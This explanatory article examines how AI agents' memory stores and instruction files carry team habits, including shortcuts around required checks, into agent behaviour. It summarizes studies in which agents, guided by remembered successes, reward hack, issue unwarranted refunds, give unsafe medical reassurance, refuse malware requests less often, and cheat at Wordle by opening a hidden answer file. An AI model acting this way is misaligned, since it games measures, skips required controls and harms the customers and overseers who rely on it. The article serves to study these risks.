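# How team memory carries workplace norms into AI agents

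## How AI agents keep notes from one job to the next

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools and follows instructions, and it can work through a job over many steps. Many agents now keep written notes between jobs. Suppose a company gives two teams agents that run on the same model and differ only in the notes they read before starting. One agent merges code without the security review that company policy requires, while the other always waits for the review. Whether the fault lies with the agent, its notes or the workplace they came from depends first on how such notes work.

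### Fixed weights, changing text

A model's behaviour comes from its weights, the very large set of numbers that training produces. In the products described below, those weights stay fixed while the model is in use, so a finished job leaves no trace in the model. Any information from earlier jobs has to arrive as text, which the surrounding software places next to the new task in the model's context window (the text that the model can take in at one time). *Anatomy of Agentic Memory* (2026), a review of such systems, describes this formally: memory affects behaviour through a retrieval term in the model's input, while the weights stay fixed.

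Most agents used to reset completely after each task. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works, points out how much this simplified safety. An agent was well behaved if its current instructions were clean and its current actions were authorized. Those checks are not enough for an agent that keeps lasting notes, even if it runs for only ten minutes a week, because a record from an earlier job can shape or authorize its next action.

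Text alone can greatly change what a model achieves. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), an agent with frozen weights stored verdicts on its past work and corrections that arrived later. With Mistral Large, it succeeded on a single attempt 2.6 times as often as a baseline that retrieved from a static collection of text. The stored experience also let the agent solve 22 of 84 previously unsolved tasks. These results show that an agent's behavior can change while its weights stay fixed, but they are gains in skill and don't show that notes change an agent's respect for rules.

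### Writing, storing, retrieving, acting

An agent's memory store is the files or database that hold text for later sessions, and each entry in it is a note. Someone, often the agent, writes a note during or after a job. The software then stores it, sometimes after merging it with other notes. When a new task comes in, the software or the agent retrieves some of the stored text, and the model works on the task with that text in its context.

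*Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the cycle with a developer's assistant. A user asks the assistant for a health-check script, a small program that tests whether a service is running, and the assistant saves a note on the workflow. In a later session, the user asks it to run the check. The assistant retrieves its note, follows it and exposes credentials, even though each request is ordinary and no attacker is involved.

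Their notation makes the role of the notes exact:

y ~ π(· | x, r(x, ℓ))

Here x is the current task, ℓ is the number of past interactions used to build the memory store, and r(x, ℓ) is the text the system retrieves from that store for the task. The model π assigns a probability to every possible response given the task and the retrieved text, and y is the response it draws. A memory-free baseline is the same model on the same task with r empty.

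Applied to the two teams, the notation gives

y₁ ~ π(· | x, r₁(x, ℓ)) and y₂ ~ π(· | x, r₂(x, ℓ)).

Both expressions have the same model and task. If the tools and settings are also the same, a stable difference between the two agents can only come from the retrieved text. A single pair of runs could differ by chance, because each response is sampled at random. Retrieval also depends on the task, so a note about urgent releases may sit in the store for months and have no effect until an urgent release comes up.

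The formula describes one moment, but the memory bank changes as the agent works. *Rosetta Memory* (2026) presents this process as a loop. At step t, the agent receives an observation o and reads a usable extract from its memory bank M. It samples an action a based on both, then appends an entry summarizing o and a, which produces the memory bank for step t + 1. An old note can therefore influence an action that the agent then records in a new note.

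An agent's memory can change the information it stores. In one failure that Al-Tawaha and colleagues document, a summarizing memory condensed two emails, one about a £15,000 severance payment and the other about a £25,000 payment, into a range for "European staff". When a third employee asked what to expect, the agent promised £20,000, a figure that neither email contained. Ding and colleagues make checking a note before it takes effect a separate stage in the cycle, which they call "the missing gate".

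### What the stores contain

Four kinds of text reach agents in this way, and they differ in who wrote them and for what purpose.

An instruction file is a plain text file of standing directions for a project, usually named something like CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md. People write it for the agent, which normally receives it at the start of a session. They know they are giving instructions, although they may not think hard about each line.

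Agents also write notes for themselves, which may record a user's correction or a fact about the code that took an hour to find. The person whose remark prompted a note may never read it.

*LiSA* (2026) describes some agents that retrieve a whole past run as an example to imitate, and others that distil many runs into written policies, pieces of code or reflections on what went wrong. Developers mostly built these methods for reasoning and planning, where a lesson is judged by whether the task succeeded. Loose retrieval is a reasonable default for such tasks because a badly chosen lesson only spoils an answer, but it is a poor default when the right decision depends on an organization's own rules, since a single misplaced lesson can then leak private data or let through an action that the agent should have refused.

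Company documents are the remaining kind. In the October release notes for its Copilot app, GitHub (2026) invites users to give a project's agents the context they need, such as Slack threads and notes from a design meeting. The people in a Slack thread were talking to each other, but the model receives their asides and complaints as background to a task, with nothing to distinguish a decision from a passing remark.

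Team memory is a store that serves the agents of one team or project. How software handles this memory is separate from what teams put into it, and two widely sold products handle it quite differently.

### Claude Code

Claude Code is a coding agent from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. It has two memory systems, CLAUDE.md files that people write and "auto memory" that the agent writes. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, the product's documentation page, divides the written files into four scopes, to which auto memory adds a fifth row:

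| Scope | Who writes it | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Organization | IT or operations staff | All users in the organization |
| User | An individual developer | That developer, in every project |
| Project | Members of the team | The whole team, through the shared code repository |
| Local | An individual developer | That developer, in one project |
| Auto memory | The agent | Later sessions on the same machine, in the same repository |

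A repository is the shared folder where a team keeps a project's code and its history. A project file is stored with the code, so a new colleague who copies the repository also gets the team's instructions.

Claude Code loads the files from the broadest scope to the narrowest. It starts with the organization's file, then loads the user's file, then the project files from the top of the directory tree down to the folder where the session began. In each folder, the local file comes after the project file. Files in folders further down load only when the agent opens something there. The software joins all the loaded files into one text, and no file overrides another. Anthropic warns in the November 2026 version that Claude may pick arbitrarily between two conflicting instructions.

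Anthropic describes these files as "context, not enforced configuration". The software delivers them as a user message, after the system prompt that opens the session, and Anthropic doesn't guarantee that the model will follow them strictly. To make an action impossible, a company has to use permission settings or a hook, a script that runs at a fixed point whatever the model does. Anthropic recommends settings for sandboxing and blocking commands, and the organization-wide file for coding standards and reminders about data handling and compliance. A company's data-handling rule and a team's shortcut around it can therefore both reach the model as context, with the rule appearing before the shortcut.

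Two colleagues' agents can also load different instructions when working in the same repository. Coding agents from several companies read an instruction file called AGENTS.md. Recent versions of Claude Code read it too, but by default only if they find no CLAUDE.md or local file in the working folder or above it. If a developer adds a private local file to a project that relies on AGENTS.md, their Claude Code stops loading the team's shared instructions, while a colleague without such a file still gets them. Anyone comparing the behaviour of two agents has to check which files each one loaded, and Claude Code has a command and a logging hook that show this.

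Auto memory is on by default in local sessions. The agent saves four types of note:

- the user's role, expertise and working preferences
- corrections from the user, and approaches that the user has confirmed
- ongoing work, deadlines and decisions that the code does not reveal
- where to find outside information, such as an issue tracker

The agent doesn't save what it could work out from the code itself, including architecture and past debugging fixes, or what the CLAUDE.md files already cover. In June 2026 the documentation still listed debugging insights and architecture notes among the things the agent saved. Now that the list is narrower, the notes mostly record how particular people want the work done.

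The file MEMORY.md is an index of these notes. At the start of each conversation, Claude Code loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the file, whichever limit comes first. The agent keeps longer notes in separate files and opens them when it judges it needs them. A note saved on disk can therefore go unread in a given session.

These self-written notes stay on one machine, so five developers on one project have five separate auto memories. A habit the agent picks up from one developer does not automatically reach the other four. To pass it on, a developer can ask the agent to add it to the project's CLAUDE.md and then share that file through the repository. The team can also set up a specialized subagent whose notes are stored in the repository.

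Anthropic's service for companies that build their own agents does not limit memory to one machine. Its announcement, *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, describes memory stores that several agents can use at once. For example, agents might have read-only access to an organization-wide store, and both read and write access to stores for individual users. A log records which agent and session each note came from. The customers in the announcement include Ando, a workplace messaging company that uses the service to capture how each organization interacts.

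### GitHub Copilot Memory

GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting service, designed the memory of its Copilot agents to be shared from the start. Its documentation describes two scopes: user-level preferences, which follow one person across repositories, and repository-level facts, such as coding conventions, build commands and project-specific rules, which belong to one repository and are available to everyone who uses Copilot Memory there. The feature is still in public preview. It is on by default for individual subscribers, but companies have to enable it. GitHub added it to the JetBrains code editors in August (GitHub, 2026).

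In January 2026 GitHub described the design with an example. An agent is reviewing a pull request, a proposed change that colleagues examine before merging it into the main code. It notices that the change updates the same version number in the client software, the server and the documentation. The agent calls a storage tool and writes an entry with four parts: a subject, the fact that the three numbers must match, citations to the exact lines of code, and the reason, which is that a mismatch can cause failures or subtle bugs.

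When another agent starts work on the repository, the software puts the most recent entries into its prompt. Before relying on an entry, the agent has to look up the cited lines. If they contradict the entry, the agent's instructions encourage it to store a corrected version. If they support the entry and it proves useful, the agent saves it again with a new date. The software deletes entries that go unused for 28 days.

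Repository facts can come only from the activity of people with write access to the repository, but the facts then reach more people. In another of GitHub's examples, the reviewing agent learns how a team formats its log files. The coding agent later applies that format to a new service, and the command-line agent uses it to find the right log for a developer who is tracking down a bug. The developers didn't have to explain the format to the agents that used it. GitHub presents this as a way to pass knowledge from experienced colleagues to newer ones.

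To test the citation check, GitHub's engineers planted false entries that contradicted the code and cited irrelevant or nonexistent lines. The agents consistently caught the contradictions and corrected the entries. The test did not cover entries that describe the code accurately but record a bad practice. If a team routinely disables failing tests, an entry that calls this the local convention would cite real lines and could pass. The check on preferences is weaker still, because their citations may be quotations from the user and Copilot judges for itself whether they still apply.

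GitHub gives its agents memory because it improves the results developers care about. In A/B tests, which compare a version of a product that has a feature with one that lacks it, developers merged 90% of the coding agent's pull requests with memory and 83% without. Positive feedback on the reviewing agent's comments rose from 75% to 77%. GitHub reports a probability below 0.00001 that chance would produce differences of this size. The seven-percentage-point rise in merges is a large gain for a change that leaves the model untouched, and it largely explains why firms want agents with memory. However, the merge rate measures whether an agent's work fits what a team's reviewers will approve, so it can also rise when reviewers approve changes without the required tests.

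## What an organizational norm is and how it gets written down

When company policy requires tests but reviewers routinely approve changes without them, the team's written standard differs from the one it follows. An agent can record either standard in its notes. Telling them apart is easier with separate terms for what an organization prescribes, what its members expect of one another, what they do, and what they gain from doing it.

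### Rule, norm, routine, shortcut and incentive

In an invented example, an insurance company judges its claims team by the number of claims it closes per day. Company policy requires a second employee to check every claim above £5,000. The check takes time, so the handlers split large claims, entering a £12,000 claim as three claims of £4,000. Nobody makes the second check, and the daily count rises by three instead of one. The team's agent, which prepares claims for entry, has this note in its memory store: "Split large claims so they go through without delay."

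| Term | Meaning | In the claims team | How it can occur alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official rule | What the organization's written policy requires | A second check above £5,000 | Nobody remembers the policy or follows it |
| Organizational norm | What members of a group in fact expect of one another | Handlers expect colleagues to split large claims | Handlers expect each other to phone bereaved customers, but seldom find the time |
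| Routine | A recurring pattern of behaviour in which several members carry out a task | One handler splits the claim and another approves the parts | Handlers pass files along in alphabetical order, and nobody would mind a change |
| Shortcut | A way of finishing a task that omits a required step | Payment without the second check | One handler secretly skips the check once |
| Incentive | What the organization measures, rewards or punishes | Claims closed per day | The company counts closed claims, and handlers still send every large one for checking |

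The definition of a routine comes from Feldman and Rafaeli (2002), who stress that a routine involves several people. A norm is harder to observe because it consists of expectations. If a new handler sends a £7,000 claim for its second check and her colleagues tell her to split such a claim next time, splitting is a norm. If nobody cares, it is only a common habit. A norm can also support the official rule, as in a team whose members rebuke anyone who skips the check.

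### How a practice settles into a group

People often give a sincere account of their work that does not match what they do. Chris Argyris and Donald Schön, who studied learning in organizations, called this account a person's espoused theory, and the principles that govern the person's behaviour the theory-in-use. If a new director asked how the claims team handles large claims, a handler might sincerely answer that they all get a second check, even if some do not. An agent can pick up both versions, because a supervisor writing an instruction file is likely to describe how the work should go, while past records show how it went.

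A practice can also outlive the people who started it. *Organizational Learning* (Levitt and March, 1988) describes organizations as turning experience into routines, a term that covers formal rules, informal conventions and the beliefs that support or contradict them. Routines give newcomers "the lessons, but not the history". Someone who joins the claims team a year after the backlog that led it to split claims will learn the practice but may never hear about the backlog. Levitt and March also note that subgroups can preserve memories that conflict with the organization's dominant account, and that much experience goes unrecorded because recording it takes too much effort. An agent that writes notes as it works reduces that effort, so habits that a team would never have put in a manual can now end up in a file.

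Walsh and Ungson (1991) define organizational memory as stored information from an organization's history that can bear on present decisions. They locate it in individuals, culture, work procedures, organizational structure and the physical workplace. In *Considering an Organization's Memory*, Ackerman and Halverson object that this list leaves out internal archives such as databases and paper files, and that Walsh and Ungson cite no empirical studies. Ackerman and Halverson studied a company's personnel hotline for 18 months. In the opening moments of one call, an employee used three software systems, the telephone system and a piece of scrap paper. They describe this as "many small memories" rather than a single large one. The claims team's practice could also be stored in several places at the same time, including the handlers' habits, the layout of a form and the agent's notes, in which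 case deleting the notes would not end it.

Some of these memories are hard to put into words. In *Organizational Routines Are Stored as Procedural Memory*, Cohen and Bacdayan (1994) had pairs of people play a card game repeatedly until they developed interlocking patterns of action. Each player had to discover sub-goals and coordinate with the other, as Egidi (1994) explains in *Routines, Hierarchies of Problems, Procedural Behaviour*. Cohen and Bacdayan argue from the players' behaviour that individuals store their parts of a routine in procedural memory, the memory for how to do things, which is "relatively automatic and inarticulate". A handler who has split claims for years may be able to show an agent how to do it without being able to explain why. Cohen and Bacdayan add that people sometimes carry a routine over into situations it doesn't suit. Routines probably depend on more than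 procedural memory. *Dynamics of Performing and Remembering Organizational Routines* (Miller, Choi and Pentland, 2012) also includes declarative memory (facts that people can state) and transactive memory (knowledge of who knows what) in its simulation of routines.

People can come to regard a breach as acceptable, a process the sociologist Diane Vaughan called the normalization of deviance in her study of the 1986 loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) summarize the case in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*. Engineers had openly documented erosion in the rubber seals of the booster rockets, but the shuttle kept returning safely, and each return seemed to confirm that the erosion was tolerable. Pressure to keep to the launch schedule shifted the burden of proof onto those who urged caution. In Vaughan's account, the managers who approved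 the launch sincerely believed that it was safe. She contrasts this with the "amoral calculator" model, in which decision-makers weigh the costs and benefits of a violation and knowingly go ahead.

Either account could fit the claims team. The handlers may know they are evading a control, or a year without a fraudulent payment may have persuaded them the control was never needed for ordinary claims. The agent's note could have the same wording in both cases, so it is poor evidence of what the handlers knew.

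### Four ways into the memory store

The simplest way for the practice to reach the store is for a supervisor to add a line to the team's instruction file. She knows about the limit, so she could write "Split claims above £5,000 to avoid the second check", and anyone familiar with the policy would recognize the breach. If she writes only that splitting avoids delay, a reader can't tell that it breaches the policy. People who write for agents often leave out the reason. Zarzycki (2026), in *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, surveyed 22,854 popular public software repositories and found that 74.0% of the directives in their instruction files had no reason attached. Only 10.8% of the repositories with such files included a reference to an incident or other evidence anywhere in those files.

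A passing correction contains even less information. Suppose an agent prepares a £9,000 claim for its second check, as policy requires. A busy handler types "no, put that through as two", and the agent saves a note. The handler has treated compliance as a mistake without mentioning the policy. Unless the agent connects the remark to the policy on its own, its note won't show that a rule is involved.

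Corrections are a common source of directions for agents. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (Ghimire and Damian, 2026) cites a survey in which developers said they changed their agents' rules mainly to correct AI errors. *Organizational Memory for Agentic Business Process Execution* (Kirchdorfer, Rebmann and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies add repeated corrections to a shared memory if a human approves them. In the paper's example, an agent matches invoices to orders. One document lets it accept price differences below €250 from preferred suppliers, while another requires a compliance review for any difference on medical equipment. An agent that learned only from corrections on office supplies could learn the €250 tolerance and miss the medical exception.

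The agent may also imitate past records without anyone telling it to. It looks up earlier claims and finds customers with two or three entries dated the same day, each a little under £5,000. Each entry looks compliant by itself, and the breach is visible only when someone compares the entries for one loss. An auditor can do this if the note cites those entries, but has nothing to follow up if it contains only the lesson.

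Records can also mislead by preserving an exception without showing that it was one. Levitt and March observe that organizations sometimes declare an exception not to be a precedent, which lets them bend a rule once and keep it afterwards. A manager might allow staff to split claims for one week after a flood and announce that the permission ends on Friday. The claims database would record the split claims but not the announcement.

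Summarizing a note can remove its warnings. Suppose the agent's original note was: "During the flood backlog the manager let us split claims above £5,000. Never for injury claims. Send the files for checking afterwards." The software later merges this with other notes about speed and keeps only the advice to split large claims. The merged note omits the limit, the manager's permission and its conditions, so a reader would have no reason to ask whether the backlog was over.

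Shanto, Islam and colleagues (2026) measured a similar kind of loss in *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files*. They had GPT-4o-mini, a model several generations old, draft sections of instruction files, then compared 278 of these sections with what the developers had written. The drafts fully preserved the developers' intent in 19.4% of cases and partly preserved it in 61.2%, while the rest were missing. Partial matches could convey a section's general purpose but omit particular requirements or conditions. The percentages do not carry over to memory summaries, because the model was drafting from retrieved examples rather than condensing a note, and newer models may do better.

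The note about splitting claims could have come from any of these sources, and it could describe a legitimate practice. A customer who has a burst pipe in March and a burglary in April has two claims, and a handler who finds both on one form should separate them. The note is only nine words long, and a reader can't tell from it whether it means this or evading the check.

### What software teams write for their agents

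Researchers have not yet surveyed the memory stores of claims teams, but they have studied the instruction files of software projects. In *Agent READMEs*, Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 2,303 of these files, which they call context files, from 1,925 repositories and sorted a sample of 332 by hand. Test procedures appeared in 75.9% of the sample, details of how to write the code in 70.8% and the structure of the system in 68.1%. Security appeared in only 14.8% and performance in 14.5%. They conclude that developers use the files to make agents functional but provide few guardrails. A project may enforce security elsewhere, for example through automated checks, so a missing section does not show that a team neglects it. Still, the files give agents much more direction on writing working code than on keeping it secure.

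The files contain norms in the sense used here, and projects disagree about them. Among files with rules on commit messages (the short descriptions attached to each change), Zarzycki found that 7.4% prohibit crediting an AI and 3.5% require it. Among files with rules on writing tests, 4.9% forbid weakening a test to make it pass. These figures are rough because language models did the sorting, and their choice of subject area matched a human reviewer's only 43–50% of the time.

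Teams rarely delete old instructions. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?*, tracked 247,694 individual instructions in 1,867 repositories and found that the number of instructions in a file more than tripled over its lifetime. Wholesale rewrites, defined as single edits that removed at least three quarters of a file, accounted for 67.2% of the instructions that disappeared. These rewrites don't require anyone to judge each instruction separately.

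Chakrabarti's explanation is that maintainers forget why an instruction is there. Deleting it safely requires knowing what it was for, and testing every combination of instructions to find out is impractical. A simple model expresses this:

h(a) ≈ ρ(a) · s(a)

Here a is the age of an instruction, counted in edits to the file, h(a) is the chance that someone deletes it at that age, ρ(a) is the chance that its original reason is still recoverable, and s(a) is the chance that it is superfluous. Chakrabarti assumes that ρ falls by a constant proportion with each edit, and estimates from the deletions that it halves about every 3.1 edits. Because ρ shrinks so fast, the chances of deletion at all later ages add up to a finite total, and the model predicts that 74.5% of instructions survive indefinitely. In the data, deletion becomes less likely with age, whereas it should become more likely if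 instructions disappeared mainly because they had gone out of date.

An experiment supports the same explanation. AI maintainers revised a set of instructions over 51 rounds, trying to meet requirements they could not see. Maintainers who could not record their reasons ended with a set 211.3% larger than a reference set. Those who could record and reread their reasons ended with one only 1.4% larger, and it met the same share of the requirements. In real files, only 0.9% of instructions had a record of why someone had added them. Far more instructions in Zarzycki's survey included a reason, probably because an instruction can include a general justification without a record of what prompted it. If the same happened in the claims team's store, a note from the flood backlog would remain long after the backlog had cleared.

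All of these files come from public software projects, which limits what they show about firms. Strangers can read a public file, so its writers have a reason to leave out anything embarrassing. A claims team's notes are private, and the team works under targets and compliance rules that many open-source projects lack. The studies also cover instruction files, whereas agents write many of their own notes. The studies are good evidence that directions accumulate without their reasons, but they do not estimate how often a firm's memory store contains a breach of the firm's policy.

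### What a check against practice can establish

Some products check a note before an agent relies on it. Copilot's agents, for example, look up the code that a note cites. If the claims agent checked its note against the claims database, it would find hundreds of split claims and keep the note. The search would show that the team splits large claims, but not that the policy allows it, because the database contains only what people did. The split claims also don't independently confirm the note, since the same habit produced both. A note that recommends a breach will therefore pass this check more easily when the team has adopted the breach more completely.

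The same test can reject a sound rule. Ghimire and Damian examined 184 rules in instruction files about which parts of a program may use which other parts. The code already violated 33 of them when they were written, and nearly all of those violations remained. They conclude that such rules often describe the design a team wants rather than the one it has, which is close to Argyris and Schön's distinction. An agent that treated existing code as the authority would discard these rules as false. In the claims team, a similar agent would discard the instruction to send every claim above £5,000 for a second check.

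Many bad notes contradict the record, including invented notes, outdated notes and notes of one person's private habit, so these tests can catch them. Copilot's agents caught the false entries that GitHub's engineers planted. Ghimire and Damian found that projects corrected 61% of the references to files and folders that had become outdated when the code moved. Those corrections came from ordinary maintenance, not an automatic test, but they show that projects can notice and fix many mismatches of this kind. A claims agent could likewise reject a note that one person may approve any claim up to £10,000 if the logs showed second checks on claims of £7,000. The tests would still miss a breach that the whole team shares, because the record and the note would agree.

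Comparing a note with the written policy is a more direct way to check whether the practice it describes is permitted. In the design by Kirchdorfer and colleagues, the system stores each rule with its source, when it applies, the required action and the purpose, and looks for conflicts between sources. A note whose stated purpose was to avoid the second check would plainly conflict with the claims policy. The note about avoiding delay might still pass, because the policy's literal wording covers only claims above £5,000 and each entry is for £4,000.

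A conflict with the policy does not settle the matter either, since written procedures leave out much of what experienced staff know. *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI* (Li and Zhao, 2026) cites Julian Orr's study of photocopier technicians, who diagnosed faults partly by using stories about cases the official documentation did not cover. Some departures from a manual are sensible exceptions that nobody has written down, and an agent that refused them all would work badly. Whoever has authority over the £5,000 limit should decide whether splitting claims is one of these exceptions, but they can only do so if the note, or something attached to it, shows that the practice involves the limit.

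## How targets and rewards decide which lessons are kept

An agent's notes can pick up a practice from an instruction, a correction or a record of how colleagues work. They can also pick one up through trial and error. The agent tries several ways of doing a job, saves notes on the attempts that a measure counts as successes, and follows those notes in later jobs. If attempts that skip a required check score slightly better, the notes will come to favour skipping it, even though nobody told the agent to.

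Reward hacking occurs when an AI system scores well on a measure but fails to achieve the purpose the measure stands for. Rewards can cause this in training by changing a model's weights. In an agent with a memory store, they can also cause it without changing the weights, by influencing which notes the agent keeps.

### A worked model

The claims team's agent can send a large claim for its second check or split it to avoid the check. Suppose the software counts a claim as a success if it closes the day it arrives, and the agent saves a note on each success. The second checker is sometimes busy, so 80% of claims sent for the full check succeed, compared with 95% of split claims. The agent handles 2,000 large claims per round and uses each practice in proportion to its share of the previous round's notes. These numbers are invented for illustration.

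At the start the agent splits 5% of the claims. Those 100 claims produce 95 successes, and the other 1,900 produce 1,520. Notes on splitting now make up 95 out of 1,615, or 5.9%, so the agent splits 5.9% of the claims in the next round. If p is the share of claims that it splits in one round, the share in the next round is

p′ = 0.95p / (0.95p + 0.80(1 − p))

The growth is easier to follow in the odds of splitting, p/(1 − p), which give the number of split claims for each fully checked one. Every round multiplies the odds by the same factor:

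p′/(1 − p′) = (95/80) · p/(1 − p)

The odds of splitting start at 1 to 19 and grow by 18.75% a round. Splitting becomes the majority practice after 18 rounds, when the odds first pass 1 (1.1875ⁿ > 19).

| Rounds completed | Share of large claims that the agent splits |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% |
| 5 | 11.1% |
| 10 | 22.7% |
| 17 | 49.4% |
| 18 | 53.7% |
| 30 | 90.1% |

As splitting increases, the overall success rate also rises, from 80.8% at the start to 93.5% after 30 rounds. A manager who watched only the success rate would see steady improvement.

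This result depends heavily on how the agent treats old notes. If it kept every note forever and drew on all of them equally, the early notes on full checks would outweigh each new batch, and splitting would take millions of rounds to reach a majority. Software that favours recent notes, as Copilot Memory does, is closer to the model.

The agent must also split at least one claim at the start, because odds of zero stay at zero. With only 20 claims a round, its first attempt at splitting might fail and the practice could disappear by chance. In the model, the agent also copies past successes without judging them. It would switch much sooner if it compared the two success rates and always chose the higher one, and it might never switch if it checked each note against the claims policy.

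Splitting stops becoming more common if skipped checks count as failures. Suppose an auditor examines some of the split claims, and the software changes each one the auditor catches from a success to a failure. If the auditor catches a fraction q of them, splitting succeeds 0.95(1 − q) of the time, which falls below 80% once q exceeds 15.8%. Catching one split claim in six would therefore make the practice shrink, even though the other five would still count as successes if they closed on time. But the correction has to reach the agent's notes. If the findings go only into a quarterly report, the notes still record successes and the odds keep growing.

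### What agents do with a record of past successes

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested the last step of this process, in which an agent reads about past successes and decides what to do next. They wrote 40 cases set in sales, customer service, medicine or finance. In each case, the agent's memory held three past successes, three past failures and the success rate of each available action. The customer service agent's instructions defined success as a customer satisfaction score of 90 or more. Each agent then received a new request, such as a question about the exchange policy. A language model and a human judged whether the memory had led the agent to act inappropriately.

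Without memory, none of the seven models tested gave an unsafe response. With memory, GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in more than 60% of cases, and the average rate was 71.8%. GPT-5 had the lowest rate of the seven and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest. Some failures were severe, such as when Gemini 2.5 Pro reassured a user with a gunshot wound and suggested deep breathing, because reassurance had earned good scores before.

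The comparison with no memory is strong evidence that the stored text caused the behaviour. It reveals less about how such text comes to be stored, because the researchers wrote the experiences themselves. The agent was also shown the definition of success and the success rates, so the incentive was explicit, and the memories did not belong to a team with its own expectations. The cases show that an agent will follow a record of high scores against the interests of the customer or the company, which is one part of how team memory could carry norms into an agent in a workplace.

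In a second experiment, one agent played customers and another played a service representative, both running on Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. An evaluator scored each exchange, and the software wrote the score and comments into the representative's memory. Customers with a faulty product had instructions to describe the fault and never ask for a refund. Over 100 rounds, the representative nonetheless came to prefer issuing refunds whatever the request. Shao and colleagues gave it ten test queries after every ten rounds and found that its behaviour was stable until it collapsed abruptly at round 60. According to their logs, the representative had granted an unreasonable refund request some time after round 50 and received a high rating, and from then on it associated refunds with high ratings.

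This change was much more sudden than the growth in the worked model. An agent in that model needs many stored successes because it copies practices in proportion to their numbers, whereas a language model can draw a general rule from reading about a single success. A company that waits to intervene until a bad practice is common in the notes could therefore be too late. However, the tests ran only every ten rounds, so the change may have taken several rounds.

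Notes can also weaken an agent's caution even when they contain no bad practice. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B work on 50 ordinary programming problems over three rounds and summarize its strategies in notes. When they then asked it to write malicious software, it refused 99.4% of the requests without the notes and 54.4% with them. The prompt may have caused some of the drop, because the version with notes also encouraged the agent to use strategies from earlier successful tasks.

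### The same test on newer models

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) repeats the 40-case test on 11 newer models. The two teams share members, so this was not an independent replication. The table shows the percentage of unsafe responses without and with memory.

| Model | Sales | Service | Medical | Financial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 40 → 100 | 0 → 100 | 0 → 50 | 0 → 0 |
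| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Thinking) | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Qwen3-max | 50 → 100 | 0 → 100 | 0 → 60 | 0 → 30 |
| Qwen3-235B (Thinking) | 40 → 80 | 0 → 90 | 0 → 60 | 0 → 40 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50 → 90 | 0 → 100 | 0 → 100 | 0 → 20 |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 | 70 → 90 | 10 → 100 | 0 → 80 | 0 → 40 |
| GLM-4.7 | 80 → 100 | 0 → 100 | 0 → 80 | 0 → 40 |
| Grok 4 | 40 → 70 | 0 → 100 | 0 → 70 | 10 → 60 |
| Kimi K2 | 60 → 80 | 0 → 90 | 0 → 50 | 0 → 40 |
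| Seed-OSS-36B | 50 → 80 | 0 → 100 | 0 → 80 | 0 → 50 |
| MiniMax M2.1 | 50 → 100 | 0 → 100 | 0 → 70 | 0 → 30 |

Memory had its clearest effect in customer service, where ten of the 11 models went from almost no unsafe responses to at least 90%. In sales, the same ten models were already unsafe in 40% to 80% of cases without memory, whereas Shao and colleagues had found a rate of zero. GLM-4.7's sales rate rose only from 80% to 100%. Someone who saw only the 100% figure would blame the notes for behaviour the model mostly showed without them, so this kind of claim needs a memory-free baseline.

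The effect of the same notes also varied greatly between models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no unsafe response in any field, with or without memory. GPT-5.2, once it had memory, was unsafe in every service case but in no financial case. The 40 cases were spread over four fields, so a single case changes a field's rate by ten percentage points and small differences mean little. But the contrast between 0% and 100% is too large to be due to chance.

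Training can change how strongly a model responds to such notes. In *ANCHOR*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the test from Shao and colleagues on small open models before and after the models trained on tasks they had generated themselves. Qwen3-8B resisted the influence of its memories in 61.0% of cases before this training and 34.1% after it. When a separate language model reviewed the training and gave feedback along the way, the figure was 73.2%. The weights changed while the test stayed the same, so the notes cannot be the only cause of the unsafe responses.

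Telling agents to be careful with their memories helped only partly. When Shao and colleagues instructed agents to treat memories as references and decide independently, the average unsafe rate fell from 71.8% to 51.4%. In the newer test, a similar prompt reduced the average across all models and fields from 66% to 53%. It eliminated GPT-5.2's unsafe responses in sales but did not reduce them in customer service, and it raised the unsafe rate in sales for two other models.

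### Cheating again after cheating once

In these tests, a high score from a customer or evaluator made a bad action look successful. Agents can also find a shortcut that wins outright. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) had agents play Wordle, a game in which the player guesses a secret five-letter word. The researchers hid the answer in one of a set of files that the agents could browse. Software recorded whether an agent opened that file, so nobody had to judge its conduct from its explanations.

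The researchers ran each model 20 times, with ten games per run, and the agent kept its full record of earlier games. The three models that cheated, GPT-5-Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, often played several games before opening the file for the first time. Once they had opened it, they cheated at a far higher rate than their overall rate. Roth and colleagues call the behaviour addictive and report that a model "almost certainly hacks again" after the first time.

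Qwen3.6-Plus and Kimi K2.5 never cheated in the ten-game runs, possibly because they didn't search the files rather than because they would have refused to use the answer. In another experiment, both opened the file in every run when the prompt told them where it was, and in no run when they had to find it themselves. The prompt also never forbade opening other files, and Roth and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may sometimes open one out of curiosity.

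A high rate of repeat cheating does not prove that remembering the first offence causes the later ones, because the agent may simply be more prone to cheat in some runs than in others. Suppose that it cheats in 90% of games in ten of the 20 runs and never in the other ten, and that no game influences the next, so memory plays no part. The overall rate of cheating is 45%, but the rate in games that follow a cheat is 90%, because all of those games come from the ten runs in which the agent cheats.

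For a single model, though, something has to make those runs dishonest from the start, because the weights are the same in every run. If the starting prompt and files are also the same, an agent that forgets each game when it ends has the same chance of cheating in every game, whatever happened in earlier ones. Lasting differences between runs must then come from the record that the agent carries forward. Memory is therefore the more likely explanation, provided that nothing else differed between runs and that the comparison does not mix models with different rates of cheating.

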